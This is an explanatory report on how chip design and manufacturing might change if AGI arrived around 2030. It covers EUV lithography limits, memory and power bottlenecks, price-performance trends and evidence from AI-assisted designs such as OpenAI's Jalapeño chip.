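# How chip design and chip production would change if AGI arrived around 2030

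## What is hardware progress, and what would AGI be asked to speed up?

A computer chip is a piece of silicon covered in transistors, the tiny electronic switches that carry out its calculations. AI companies train and run their systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, so the amount of AI the world can use depends partly on how good those chips are and how many exist. Hardware progress usually means growth in the computing power these chips provide, which comes from better designs, finer manufacturing and more factories.

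Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do at a computer, at least as well and as cheaply. If AGI arrived around 2030, chip companies could hand much of their research, design and planning to it, and it would in turn run on the resulting chips. How much faster hardware would improve depends on how much of chipmaking is work done at a computer.

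The answer also depends on what "AGI" includes. One working definition is AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. That includes most desk jobs at a chip company, from designing circuits to scheduling a factory's machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay on how AI might speed up its own development, focuses mainly on automating all cognitive research and development at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the most important manufacturing machines. It treats robots that mine the materials and build and run the factories as a separate development that will probably come later.

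An AI that works only through a computer could draw up plans for a new factory in days, but people would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines. Capable robots would reduce the need for that human labor. The speed of an AI's work also matters, separately from the range of tasks it can do. Engineers who work ten times faster would be a smaller change than a research workforce that keeps growing as long as companies add chips to run it.

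### Technology, production and price

People often use "hardware progress" for several quantities that can move in different directions. Chip technology is how much computing a chip delivers per dollar of manufacturing cost and per watt of power. Chip production is the number of chips factories make in a year. Price is what buyers pay, and it depends on demand as well as supply. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys.

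Chip technology and production can both improve while price-performance gets worse, as an invented example shows. In the first year, factories make 1 million AI chips, each delivering one unit of computing, and sell them at $10,000 each. Three years later, each chip delivers two units and the factories make 1.5 million of them, so the yearly supply of new computing has tripled. But AI has become so useful that companies want five times as much computing as before, and they bid the price of a chip up to $24,000. A unit of computing now costs $12,000, which makes price-performance a sixth worse than in the first year.

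Something similar happened in 2026 to the H100, an older Nvidia AI chip. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel put the full cost of deploying an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. If companies could buy unlimited newer, faster chips, the H100's rental value should fall to about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI labs signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel founded, reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Patel attributes the high prices to a shortage of new chips and to better AI models, which got more valuable work out of the same chip.

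AGI would also push up the price of computing. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that a chip able to do the job of a knowledge worker who produces six figures of value a year would pay for itself in a couple of months. Buyers who expected that would bid more for chips, so computing could become both more plentiful and more expensive, at least until production caught up.

Chip technology is hard to reduce to one number. Manufacturers label each generation of their process, or process node, with a nominal size such as 3 nanometres (nm), but these labels miss some of the progress. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations share a node, yet Patel estimates that Blackwell performs roughly 20 times better when serving certain large language models at a brisk speed. Its raw arithmetic is only two or three times faster. Much of the remaining gain comes from how quickly data moves within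 and between the chips, which depends on design and packaging.

### From an idea to a data centre

Few companies make an AI chip alone. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI's engineers designed the chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica contributed the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). For Google's TPU chips, according to Jon Peddie Research, Broadcom translates Google's specifications into designs that a factory can make and coordinates fabrication with TSMC. Nvidia designs its own chips but leaves the manufacturing to others.

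Chip design starts with the architecture. Planners set targets for speed, power, area and cost, and architects divide the chip into blocks, such as matrix-multiplication units and fast memory. Engineers then write the circuit description, code that specifies where data moves on each tick of the chip's clock. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that only 20–30% of this code is custom in most modern designs. Companies license the rest as ready-made blocks from suppliers such as Arm.

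The next step is verification, which means checking that the circuit does what its designers intended before anyone pays to make it. Simulators feed the design millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For smaller critical blocks, engineers can use mathematical proof tools that cover every possible input, but these tools run out of capacity on large blocks. According to Wong and colleagues, verification takes up to 70% of a project's total effort. It takes this much because mistakes are expensive. A single set of the stencils used to manufacture the most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars.

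Software then turns the circuit description into logic gates and creates the physical layout by placing each gate on the silicon and routing the wires between them. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the electronic design automation tools used for these steps. The layout has to follow thousands of the manufacturer's geometric rules. Early versions of the rules are based only on simulation, and the manufacturer revises them as it gets results from test wafers. A team designing for a new node therefore depends on physical results long before it has a chip of its own. When the layout passes its final checks, the team sends the file to the factory, a step called tape-out.

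The factory is called a fab, short for fabrication plant. TSMC runs fabs for other companies, while Samsung and Intel both design and manufacture chips. Inside, machines build up patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. In the cycle described in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through or off a stencil, called a mask, projecting a shrunken image of its pattern onto the resist. Etching then cuts the pattern into the film, and a beam of ions may then change how well parts of the silicon conduct. The fab repeats this for each layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with those beneath it to within nanometres.

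Lithography limits how small transistors can be, because printing finer patterns requires shorter-wavelength light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm or longer. Fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm for the finest layers. Patel counts about 70 masks for a 3 nm wafer, about 20 of which need EUV.

EUV light is difficult to make and steer. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* describes a source that fires 60,000 droplets of tin a second into a vacuum. A laser from the German company TRUMPF hits each droplet twice, first to spread it out and then to heat it to about 220,000°C so that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to run in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, but still reflects at most about 70% of the light that reaches it.

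Every leading AI chip, whoever designs it, depends on EUV machines, which only ASML sells. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of the optics for these machines. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that just two sites, both in Germany, can build the optical columns, and that ASML's annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on how many systems ASML can produce. Total output for 2026 is about 65 standard EUV machines.

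Some chips on every finished wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large chips, raising the yield from 70% to 90% gives the fab 54 chips to sell instead of 42, from the same machines and nearly the same materials. Dust is one cause of failure, so the air in a leading fab's cleanroom holds no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre. Other faults come from machines that drift out of adjustment or from interactions between steps hundreds of operations apart. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers, tracing the faults and adjusting the process, none of which requires a new building.

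The processor then needs memory. AI chips spend much of their time fetching a model's stored numbers, and ordinary memory cannot deliver them fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through thousands of short wires. Patel estimates that one stack of HBM4, the current type, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, compared with 64 to 128 gigabytes a second for ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, and TSMC joins it to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS.

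Memory has become the largest component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of component costs for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for processor silicon. A breakthrough that halved the cost of the processor silicon would therefore cut component costs by 6 or 7%. According to Epoch AI, the same four companies used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. An AI company that needs more processor silicon can therefore outbid other buyers, such as phone makers, but it can't get much more HBM unless manufacturers expand their memory factories.

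A chip that has passed every simulation still needs physical testing. Engineers mount the first samples on test boards, look for errors and often order a revised version. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a second version of Jalapeño was already in TSMC's fab, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first, and that most of the planned output would come late in 2027. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists the work remaining at that point, including production qualification, more mature software and preparation for running the chip at scale. Technicians then have to install racks of the chips in a data centre with enough power and cooling.

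### Thinking, experiment and construction

These steps require three kinds of work, and AGI would affect each differently. Thinking is anything a person could finish at a computer. Experiment means getting a physical result that nobody can yet calculate reliably. Construction is making and moving physical things, such as wafers, machines or fabs. Most parts of the industry need all three.

| Part of the industry | Thinking | Experiment | Construction |
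|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Architecture, circuit description, verification, layout | Tests of the first samples | Masks and sample wafers |
| Manufacturing process | Ideas for new transistors, analysis of faults | Test wafers, yield improvement | Fabs, new equipment, volume production |
| Lithography machines | Optical and mechanical design | Prototype trials, calibration | Mirrors, lasers, final assembly |
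| Memory and packaging | Design of stacks and connections | Heat and reliability tests | Memory fabs and packaging lines |
| Data centres | Site plans, software | Trial runs of full racks | Buildings, power, cooling |

Some of the boundaries in the table are less clear than they look. Verification resembles experiment because engineers run test after test, but the tests run on computers, so AGI could take them over and more computing power would speed them up. Engineers also do much of the work of improving yield at a screen, but the data they study comes from real wafers, so without new wafers even a brilliant analyst would soon run out of new data.

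The hard cases are mostly in the middle column. Forethought counts semiconductor research as cognitive work, but accepts that hardware experiments must happen in the physical world. In a made-up example, a new chip takes ten months of thinking, then eight months of waiting for wafers and test results. AI that thinks ten times faster would cut the total from 18 months to nine, and even infinitely fast thinking would cut it only to eight. To go below eight months, the AI would have to choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them, or find ways to run each one faster. If it halved the waiting, the ten-times-faster AI would finish in five months.

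## Where will chips stand in 2030 if AI gives no special help?

Chips were getting better and more plentiful long before AGI, so AGI accelerates progress only if it raises the pace above what it would have been otherwise. The simplest forecast of that baseline pace extends recent trends to 2030. These trends already reflect some help from AI, which engineers have used in chip design for several years. The baseline assumes only that this help doesn't suddenly become much more important.

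### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, the research group divided the chips' combined peak computing power by the amount buyers spent on them. After adjusting for inflation, it found that a dollar bought about 49% more computing power each year, or twice as much every 1.7 years. The estimate uses only 12 quarters of data, and its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%.

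The improvement was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, price-performance rose by just 6% a year. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation. A trend that depends so much on one product launch could be misleading, but a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much computing power per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower rate over a longer period, with price-performance doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

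By the end of 2030, computing would be about seven times cheaper than at the end of 2025 with growth of 49% a year, and four times cheaper with growth of 32%.

Some of this growth could come from lower profit margins instead of better chips. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much peak computing as a dollar spent on a GB300. Much of that difference arises because Epoch AI priced Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, buyers would get more computing per dollar even if the chips stayed the same.

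Epoch AI gives two inconsistent growth rates for chips' energy efficiency. One is roughly 40% a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or about 29% a year. Its own example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Depending on which rate is right, chips sold at the end of 2030 would do between 3.6 and 5.4 times as much computation per watt as those sold five years earlier.

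Computing power per unit of chip area has grown at a similar rate. According to Patel, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Blackwell up to about 2,000 trillion. But a Blackwell chip has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the A100's single piece, so computing power per square millimetre rose about threefold in four years, or 34% a year. Smaller transistors probably contributed most of that, perhaps 25% a year, and better circuit design the remaining 10% or so.

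All these figures describe peak performance, which is what a chip could do if data always arrived on time. The gains on real work can be larger. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for plain 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on peak performance would miss much of this improvement.

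### Which sources of improvement are running out

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, a 2025 survey, groups the gains of the past decade into finer manufacturing, advanced packaging, circuits built for matrix arithmetic, and shorter number formats. It concludes that finer manufacturing alone can't keep up with demand for AI computing. The other three have made up the difference so far, but at least one of them can't improve much further.

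Some of the past gains in chip speed came from shortening the numbers that AI models use. Computers used to run these models on 32-bit numbers, meaning numbers written with 32 binary digits. Developers then found ways to make models work with 16 bits, 8 and sometimes just 4. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second, so going from 32 bits to 4 gives up to an eightfold gain. A 2-bit number can take only four values, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shrink the numbers further.

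The end of this trend toward shorter numbers will have little effect on the 49% figure, because Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it was working with. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. But AI companies did benefit from the shorter numbers, so they have gained more than the figure measures. Most of that extra gain will probably have ended by 2030.

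Architecture has also delivered a large gain that designers can't easily repeat. An ordinary processor has to handle any program, so much of its silicon goes to circuits that control what it does next. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the computer scientist John Hennessy compares an Intel processor core, where control takes up 30% of the silicon and arithmetic 21%, with Google's second TPU, a specialised AI chip where control takes up 2% and arithmetic 39%. Cutting control further could free at most another 2% of the silicon. Hennessy describes the easy gains from specialised chips as "largely harvested" and expects further progress to require new algorithms, models and architectures together.

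Designers can still save a lot of energy by moving less data. According to Hennessy's slides, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. A design that reuses each number more often before fetching the next one can therefore use much less energy, even if it does arithmetic the same way.

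Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly. TSMC's 3 nm process arrived in 2023, and *The pace of progress 4 years later* estimates that it and its later revision made the densest chips only about 35% denser. Measured from Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020, that is about 10% a year. The M1 was unusually dense for its time, so this comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown. Hennessy also shows that more time is passing between process nodes, and that the memory cells built into processors are shrinking less than the logic around them.

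Smaller transistors have stopped being much cheaper, too. Estimates suggest that moving from 5 nm to 3 nm shrank a circuit by about a third but cut the cost per transistor by only about 4%, partly because a 3 nm wafer costs roughly a quarter more. AI chips still have at least one more step available. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses 3 nm, and Patel expects AI chips to follow phone chips onto TSMC's 2 nm process.

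Packaging has more room to improve than the other three. Manufacturers can already join several pieces of silicon so that they work almost like one large chip. Blackwell has two such pieces, and the planned Rubin Ultra has four. This helps because large AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. Patel estimates that data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks.

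But packaging mostly improves the performance of a whole system and does less to reduce the cost of each operation, because a chip made of four pieces still needs four pieces' worth of silicon. The next step would be to stack processors, and Hennessy lists cooling, connection density, reliability and yield as the problems to solve.

The lower half of the fourfold-to-sevenfold range looks more likely for 2030, because there is little left to gain from changing number formats, architectural improvements are yielding less, and transistors are hardly getting cheaper. Even that would require chip companies to keep increasing their research spending, as they have throughout the period these trends cover.

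### How many chips could the EUV machines make?

The supply of computing has been growing much faster than chip technology has improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. The largest systems have grown at a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses data on more than 500 machines, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025.

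Growth was even faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when the H100 went on sale in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect the wait for Rubin, which had not contributed to Nvidia's reported sales by July 2026.

Spending can keep driving growth only if factories can make the extra chips. In March 2026 Patel counted ASML's EUV machines to estimate how many chips factories could make in 2030, measured in gigawatts of data-centre capacity. One gigawatt can power roughly a million US homes.

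Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and memory wafers average around five passes each, which brings the total to about 2 million.

An EUV machine can process about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time. Over a year, that comes to:

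75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. At $300–400 million each, they cost about $1.2 billion together, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data centre they supply.

Patel thinks chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and around 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could produce enough chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres every year.

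For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips it had counted by January 2026 would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, excluding the extra power used by servers and buildings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. On Patel's numbers, that would take about a quarter of the world's supply.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because it assigns every machine to AI, although Patel says phones and computers will keep some of the capacity, and because it counts machines that ASML will ship during 2030 as if they had been working since January. It may be too low because it assumes that the machines don't get faster. ASML has been improving their speed for years and plans to double the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. The estimate also assumes that a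 gigawatt of chips in 2030 will need as many EUV passes as a gigawatt of Rubin, but finer processes may need more passes, and a new kind of memory might need fewer.

ASML has become more ambitious since Patel made his estimate. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard, or "low-NA", EUV machines. Newer high-NA machines have a larger numerical aperture, meaning their optics gather a wider cone of light, and can print finer patterns. ASML planned to add 30% to its low-NA capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. It separately announced the same increases for its best deep-ultraviolet machines, of which it can make around 130 in 2026. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates the EUV plan into 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

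In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that customers had already booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October, he said that even the planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand. ASML now wants to expand capacity beyond the second 30% increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that the company began building a second major campus in Eindhoven in September.

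The table below repeats Patel's calculation with these plans. It starts from 275 existing machines, the middle of Patel's range, and adds 65 for 2026, 85 for 2027 and 110 for 2028. ASML has not announced figures for 2029 or 2030, so in one case output stays at 110 a year and in another it keeps growing by 30% a year. The last three rows relax Patel's other assumptions one at a time. The 70% share for AI and the speed of 100 wafers an hour are illustrations, not forecasts.

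| Case | Machines working in 2030 | Machines per gigawatt | Share making AI chips | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 3.5 | 100% | 200 |
| ASML's plan, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 3.5 | 100% | 215 |
| ASML's plan, then 30% growth a year | 864 | 3.5 | 100% | 245 |
| 110 a year, without machines shipped in 2030 | 645 | 3.5 | 100% | 185 |
| As above, with other products keeping 30% | 645 | 3.5 | 70% | 130 |
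| As above, at 100 wafers an hour | 645 | 2.6 | 70% | 170 |

ASML's new plan to make 110 machines a year by 2028 is well ahead of the schedule Patel had in mind, but it raises the total for 2030 by only about 8%, because most of the machines that will be running then either exist already or were part of the original forecast. The share that goes to AI and the speed of each machine both make a bigger difference. Some of the extra speed could come from upgrades that ASML sells for machines chipmakers already own.

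ASML can't quickly raise output to meet demand because its specialised suppliers need years to expand. Chipmakers could partly make up for the shortage by returning to older factories. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, suggested making AI chips at 7 nm, which is possible without EUV, and guessed that this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if companies became desperate enough for computing, but he expects the loss in performance to be larger than the difference in transistor size suggests. A 7 nm chip has less computing power, so a model has to be spread over more chips, which spend more time sending data to each other.

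### Memory, packaging and power

EUV machines are not the main constraint yet. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for several years, and a new fab takes about two years to build. Patel therefore expects little relief before late 2027 or 2028.

Until then, AI companies can get more memory mainly by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. This is inefficient because a wafer of high-bandwidth memory stores only a third to a quarter as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis projects that smartphone sales could fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, with cheap phones seeing the largest drop.

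New fabs will ease the memory shortage, but they will also need EUV machines, so memory and processors will increasingly compete for the same equipment. 3D DRAM, a design that stacks memory cells vertically, could ease this competition because it would store far more data per EUV pass. Manufacturers hope to introduce it around the end of the decade, but they would have to re-equip their fabs, so it probably won't do much for supply in 2030.

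Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck a couple of years ago. It is much simpler than making the chips, and manufacturers expanded it fairly quickly once they saw the demand. Patel doesn't expect it to be the limiting step in 2030.

Power is harder to rule out as a limit on AI. Patel argues that it won't hold AI back for long because data centres take less than a year to build, while fabs take two to three. But Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, which is as long as some fabs take. Still, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A company that can't get a grid connection can also install gas turbines on site, whereas a fab that can't get a machine from ASML has no other supplier.

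But adding 200 gigawatts a year would mean adding several times as much power each year as all the world's AI data centres drew in late 2025. They drew tens of gigawatts then, about as much as New York state does at its peak. If governments or local residents slowed construction, power could become the tighter limit again, especially in the cases near the top of the table.

Patel expects lithography to become the main bottleneck in 2028 or 2029. ASML has admitted that it will fall short in 2027, which suggests that this could happen sooner, although fabs will still need buildings to put the machines in. China is unlikely to ease this bottleneck by 2030. Patel thinks China will have working EUV machines by then but won't yet be able to make many of them.

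### How much computing that would provide

A gigawatt of chips in 2030 will do more work than a gigawatt today, so computing will grow faster than gigawatts. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the country has received about 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022, so the global figure for 2026 might be around 28 gigawatts. The table's range for 2030, 130 to 245 gigawatts, is about five to nine times as much. Four years of better energy efficiency would also multiply the computing from each gigawatt by roughly three or four.

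Together, these figures imply the AI chips made in 2030 will provide between 13 and 34 times as much computing power as those made in 2026. That is growth of 1.9 to 2.4 times a year, a little slower than the current 2.5. These numbers are rough and depend on buyers still wanting all the chips the machines can make.

Much of this growth would come from AI taking over chipmaking capacity that now serves phones and computers, which can happen only once. Supplying 28 gigawatts takes roughly 100 EUV machines, or about a third of those in use in 2026. This shift can keep AI growing quickly for a few years, but after that growth depends on new machines. If ASML were adding 110 machines a year to a fleet of about 750, capacity would grow by only 15% a year. With energy efficiency improving at its recent rate, the supply of new computing would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 a year, or more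 if ASML also made each machine faster. If AGI arrived in 2030, supply would be growing at that slower rate.

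## How much does AI already speed up chip design?

The baseline forecast assumes that AI keeps helping chip designers about as much as it does now. That help is the only direct evidence of what a more capable AI might do for chip design, and by late 2026 companies had published enough about it for a rough estimate. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running language models. OpenAI used its own models to help design the chip and write its software, but most of the published numbers come from OpenAI itself.

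### How long did Jalapeño take?

OpenAI reported that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced, high-performance custom chip. Shan and colleagues give about 16 months. Both figures can be right because they are measured from different starting points.

The 16 months run from mid-2024, when OpenAI hired the first members of the team, to tape-out in November 2025. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from OpenAI's conference talk in August, dates the architecture concept to late 2024 and counts the nine months from the first version of the circuit description, which puts their start in about February 2025. By then OpenAI had already recruited engineers and decided roughly what kind of chip to build.

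Estimates of the usual time also depend on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* says designing a custom chip from scratch takes one and a half to two years, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says it takes two to three years to go from concept to tape-out. The table pairs each way of counting with the estimate that fits it best.

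| Starting point | Jalapeño, months to tape-out | Usual time, months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | about 16 | 24–36 | 1.5–2.3 times |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | about 12 | 24–36 | 2–3 times |
| First circuit description, early 2025 | 9 | 18–24 | 2–2.7 times |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, since both of its figures start from the concept. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) similarly reports that OpenAI halved typical development times. So the project went two or perhaps three times faster than usual.

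AI was only one reason for the short schedule. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Tom's Hardware thought it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI, and pointed out that Broadcom saves time by reusing much of its logic across custom chips. Shan and colleagues believe the schedule shows that AI is accelerating chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team.

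Some of those choices made the job easier. Jalapeño's matrix engine is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, like the ones in Google's TPUs. Its memory system and internal network are simpler than those of Nvidia's chips, and the chip didn't have to run software written for an earlier generation. OpenAI's engineers also used XLS, a language that lets them describe what a circuit should compute while software works out much of the timing. But the chip wasn't simple in every respect, as its cores can carry out instructions out of order while they wait for data, which Shan and colleagues describe as a large departure from other AI chips.

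Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so it's hard to say how much of the speed-up AI caused. Suppose Broadcom's experience and the simpler design alone would have cut a two-year project to 16 months. AI would then have cut it to 12 months, a speed-up of 1.3. If those advantages had saved no time, AI's speed-up would be 2. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

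The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the project in early 2025, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A team starting today would have much better AI from the first day. OpenAI was already well into developing a second-generation chip in August 2026. Its schedule will give some evidence of how much better AI speeds up the work, although that team will also save time by starting from a working chip.

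A team that designs a chip in one year instead of three gets it out sooner and doesn't have to guess as far ahead about which AI models the chip will run. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap for AI and hardware research (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to anticipate models that don't exist yet.

### Writing and improving circuits

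AI's best-measured contribution to Jalapeño was to shrink its arithmetic circuits. In this kind of work, the model reads the code for a working circuit and proposes a rewrite that should do the same job with fewer gates. Conventional design software from Synopsys then checks whether the new version behaves like the old one and estimates its area, speed and power use. The model can use the results to try again.

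According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI said that AI had reduced the area of the chip's SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") units by 8% and of its matrix engine by 10%. SIMD units, also called vector units, apply one operation to many numbers at once. In November 2026 OpenAI published more detail in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. 凤凰网's summary of that report also gives 10% for the matrix engine, but 13% for the vector units. The November figures count only standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that make up most of a digital circuit. The 8% figure may be lower because it also includes memory and other parts of the unit.

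The gains on single circuits were larger. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, while a redesigned adder was about 15% smaller at the same speed. ServeTheHome's notes list a 56% gain on another multiplier, but not what improved. OpenAI says tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

Shan and colleagues add that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and power use than the initial blocks. But engineers would normally have improved the initial blocks even without AI, so the figures probably overstate how much AI improved the final chip.

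The benefit is also smaller for the whole chip. Arithmetic circuits took up 39% of the silicon in Google's second TPU. If Jalapeño is similar, making all its arithmetic circuits 10% smaller would shrink the chip by about 4%. Price-performance has been improving by 32–49% a year, so a 4% saving is equivalent to at most five to seven weeks of ordinary progress.

OpenAI has since worked with AMD on blocks of its flagship graphics processors (GPUs), which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this amounted to about a year of normal design progress in less than five months, which would make this kind of work at least 2.4 times as fast. The same approach improved important blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU by single-digit percentages.

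AMD has already used some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because AMD would bear the cost of a faulty circuit. But 14% was the best result, not the average, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) cautions that gains on individual blocks don't mean a whole GPU improves by the same amount.

Google DeepMind had reported a smaller result of this kind in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025). The AlphaEvolve system uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit that TPUs use for matrix multiplication, and removing them saved area and power. TPU designers checked the change, and Google planned to include it in a coming chip. However, the software that later turns the circuit description into gates had found the same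 saving independently.

That is a general problem with measuring improvements early in the design process, because conventional software might have made them later anyway. OpenAI avoided it with Jalapeño's multiplier by measuring the 15% reduction in area after that software had finished.

OpenAI also ran a more controlled test, with 9,881 scored runs, on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, models tried to make the existing processor do more work in a given time. In the other, they wrote a processor from a specification. When each model could use about 112,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), GPT-6.2 Astra was best at improving both processors. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, so this ability is still improving quickly.

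All five models that OpenAI tested scored higher when they wrote a new processor than when they improved an existing one. On a normalised scale, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 for a new PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for a new Ibex. But the specification let models leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions, which makes a fast processor easier to build, so the higher scores don't mean that designing a product from scratch is easier for AI. OpenAI says future tests need stricter requirements, limits on chip area and timing checks that take the physical design into account. Both processors are also tiny compared with an AI chip.

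Tests by organisations that aren't selling the model are more useful for judging such claims, but they go out of date quickly. In *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), Nathaniel Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia tested language models on 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. Verilog is one of the main languages for describing circuits. The best model at the time wrote correct code on its first try for 34% of the code-writing problems. Models have improved so much since then that the score is mainly useful as a baseline. Chen and colleagues call for open datasets and standard benchmarks for chip-design software, partly so that others can reproduce results.

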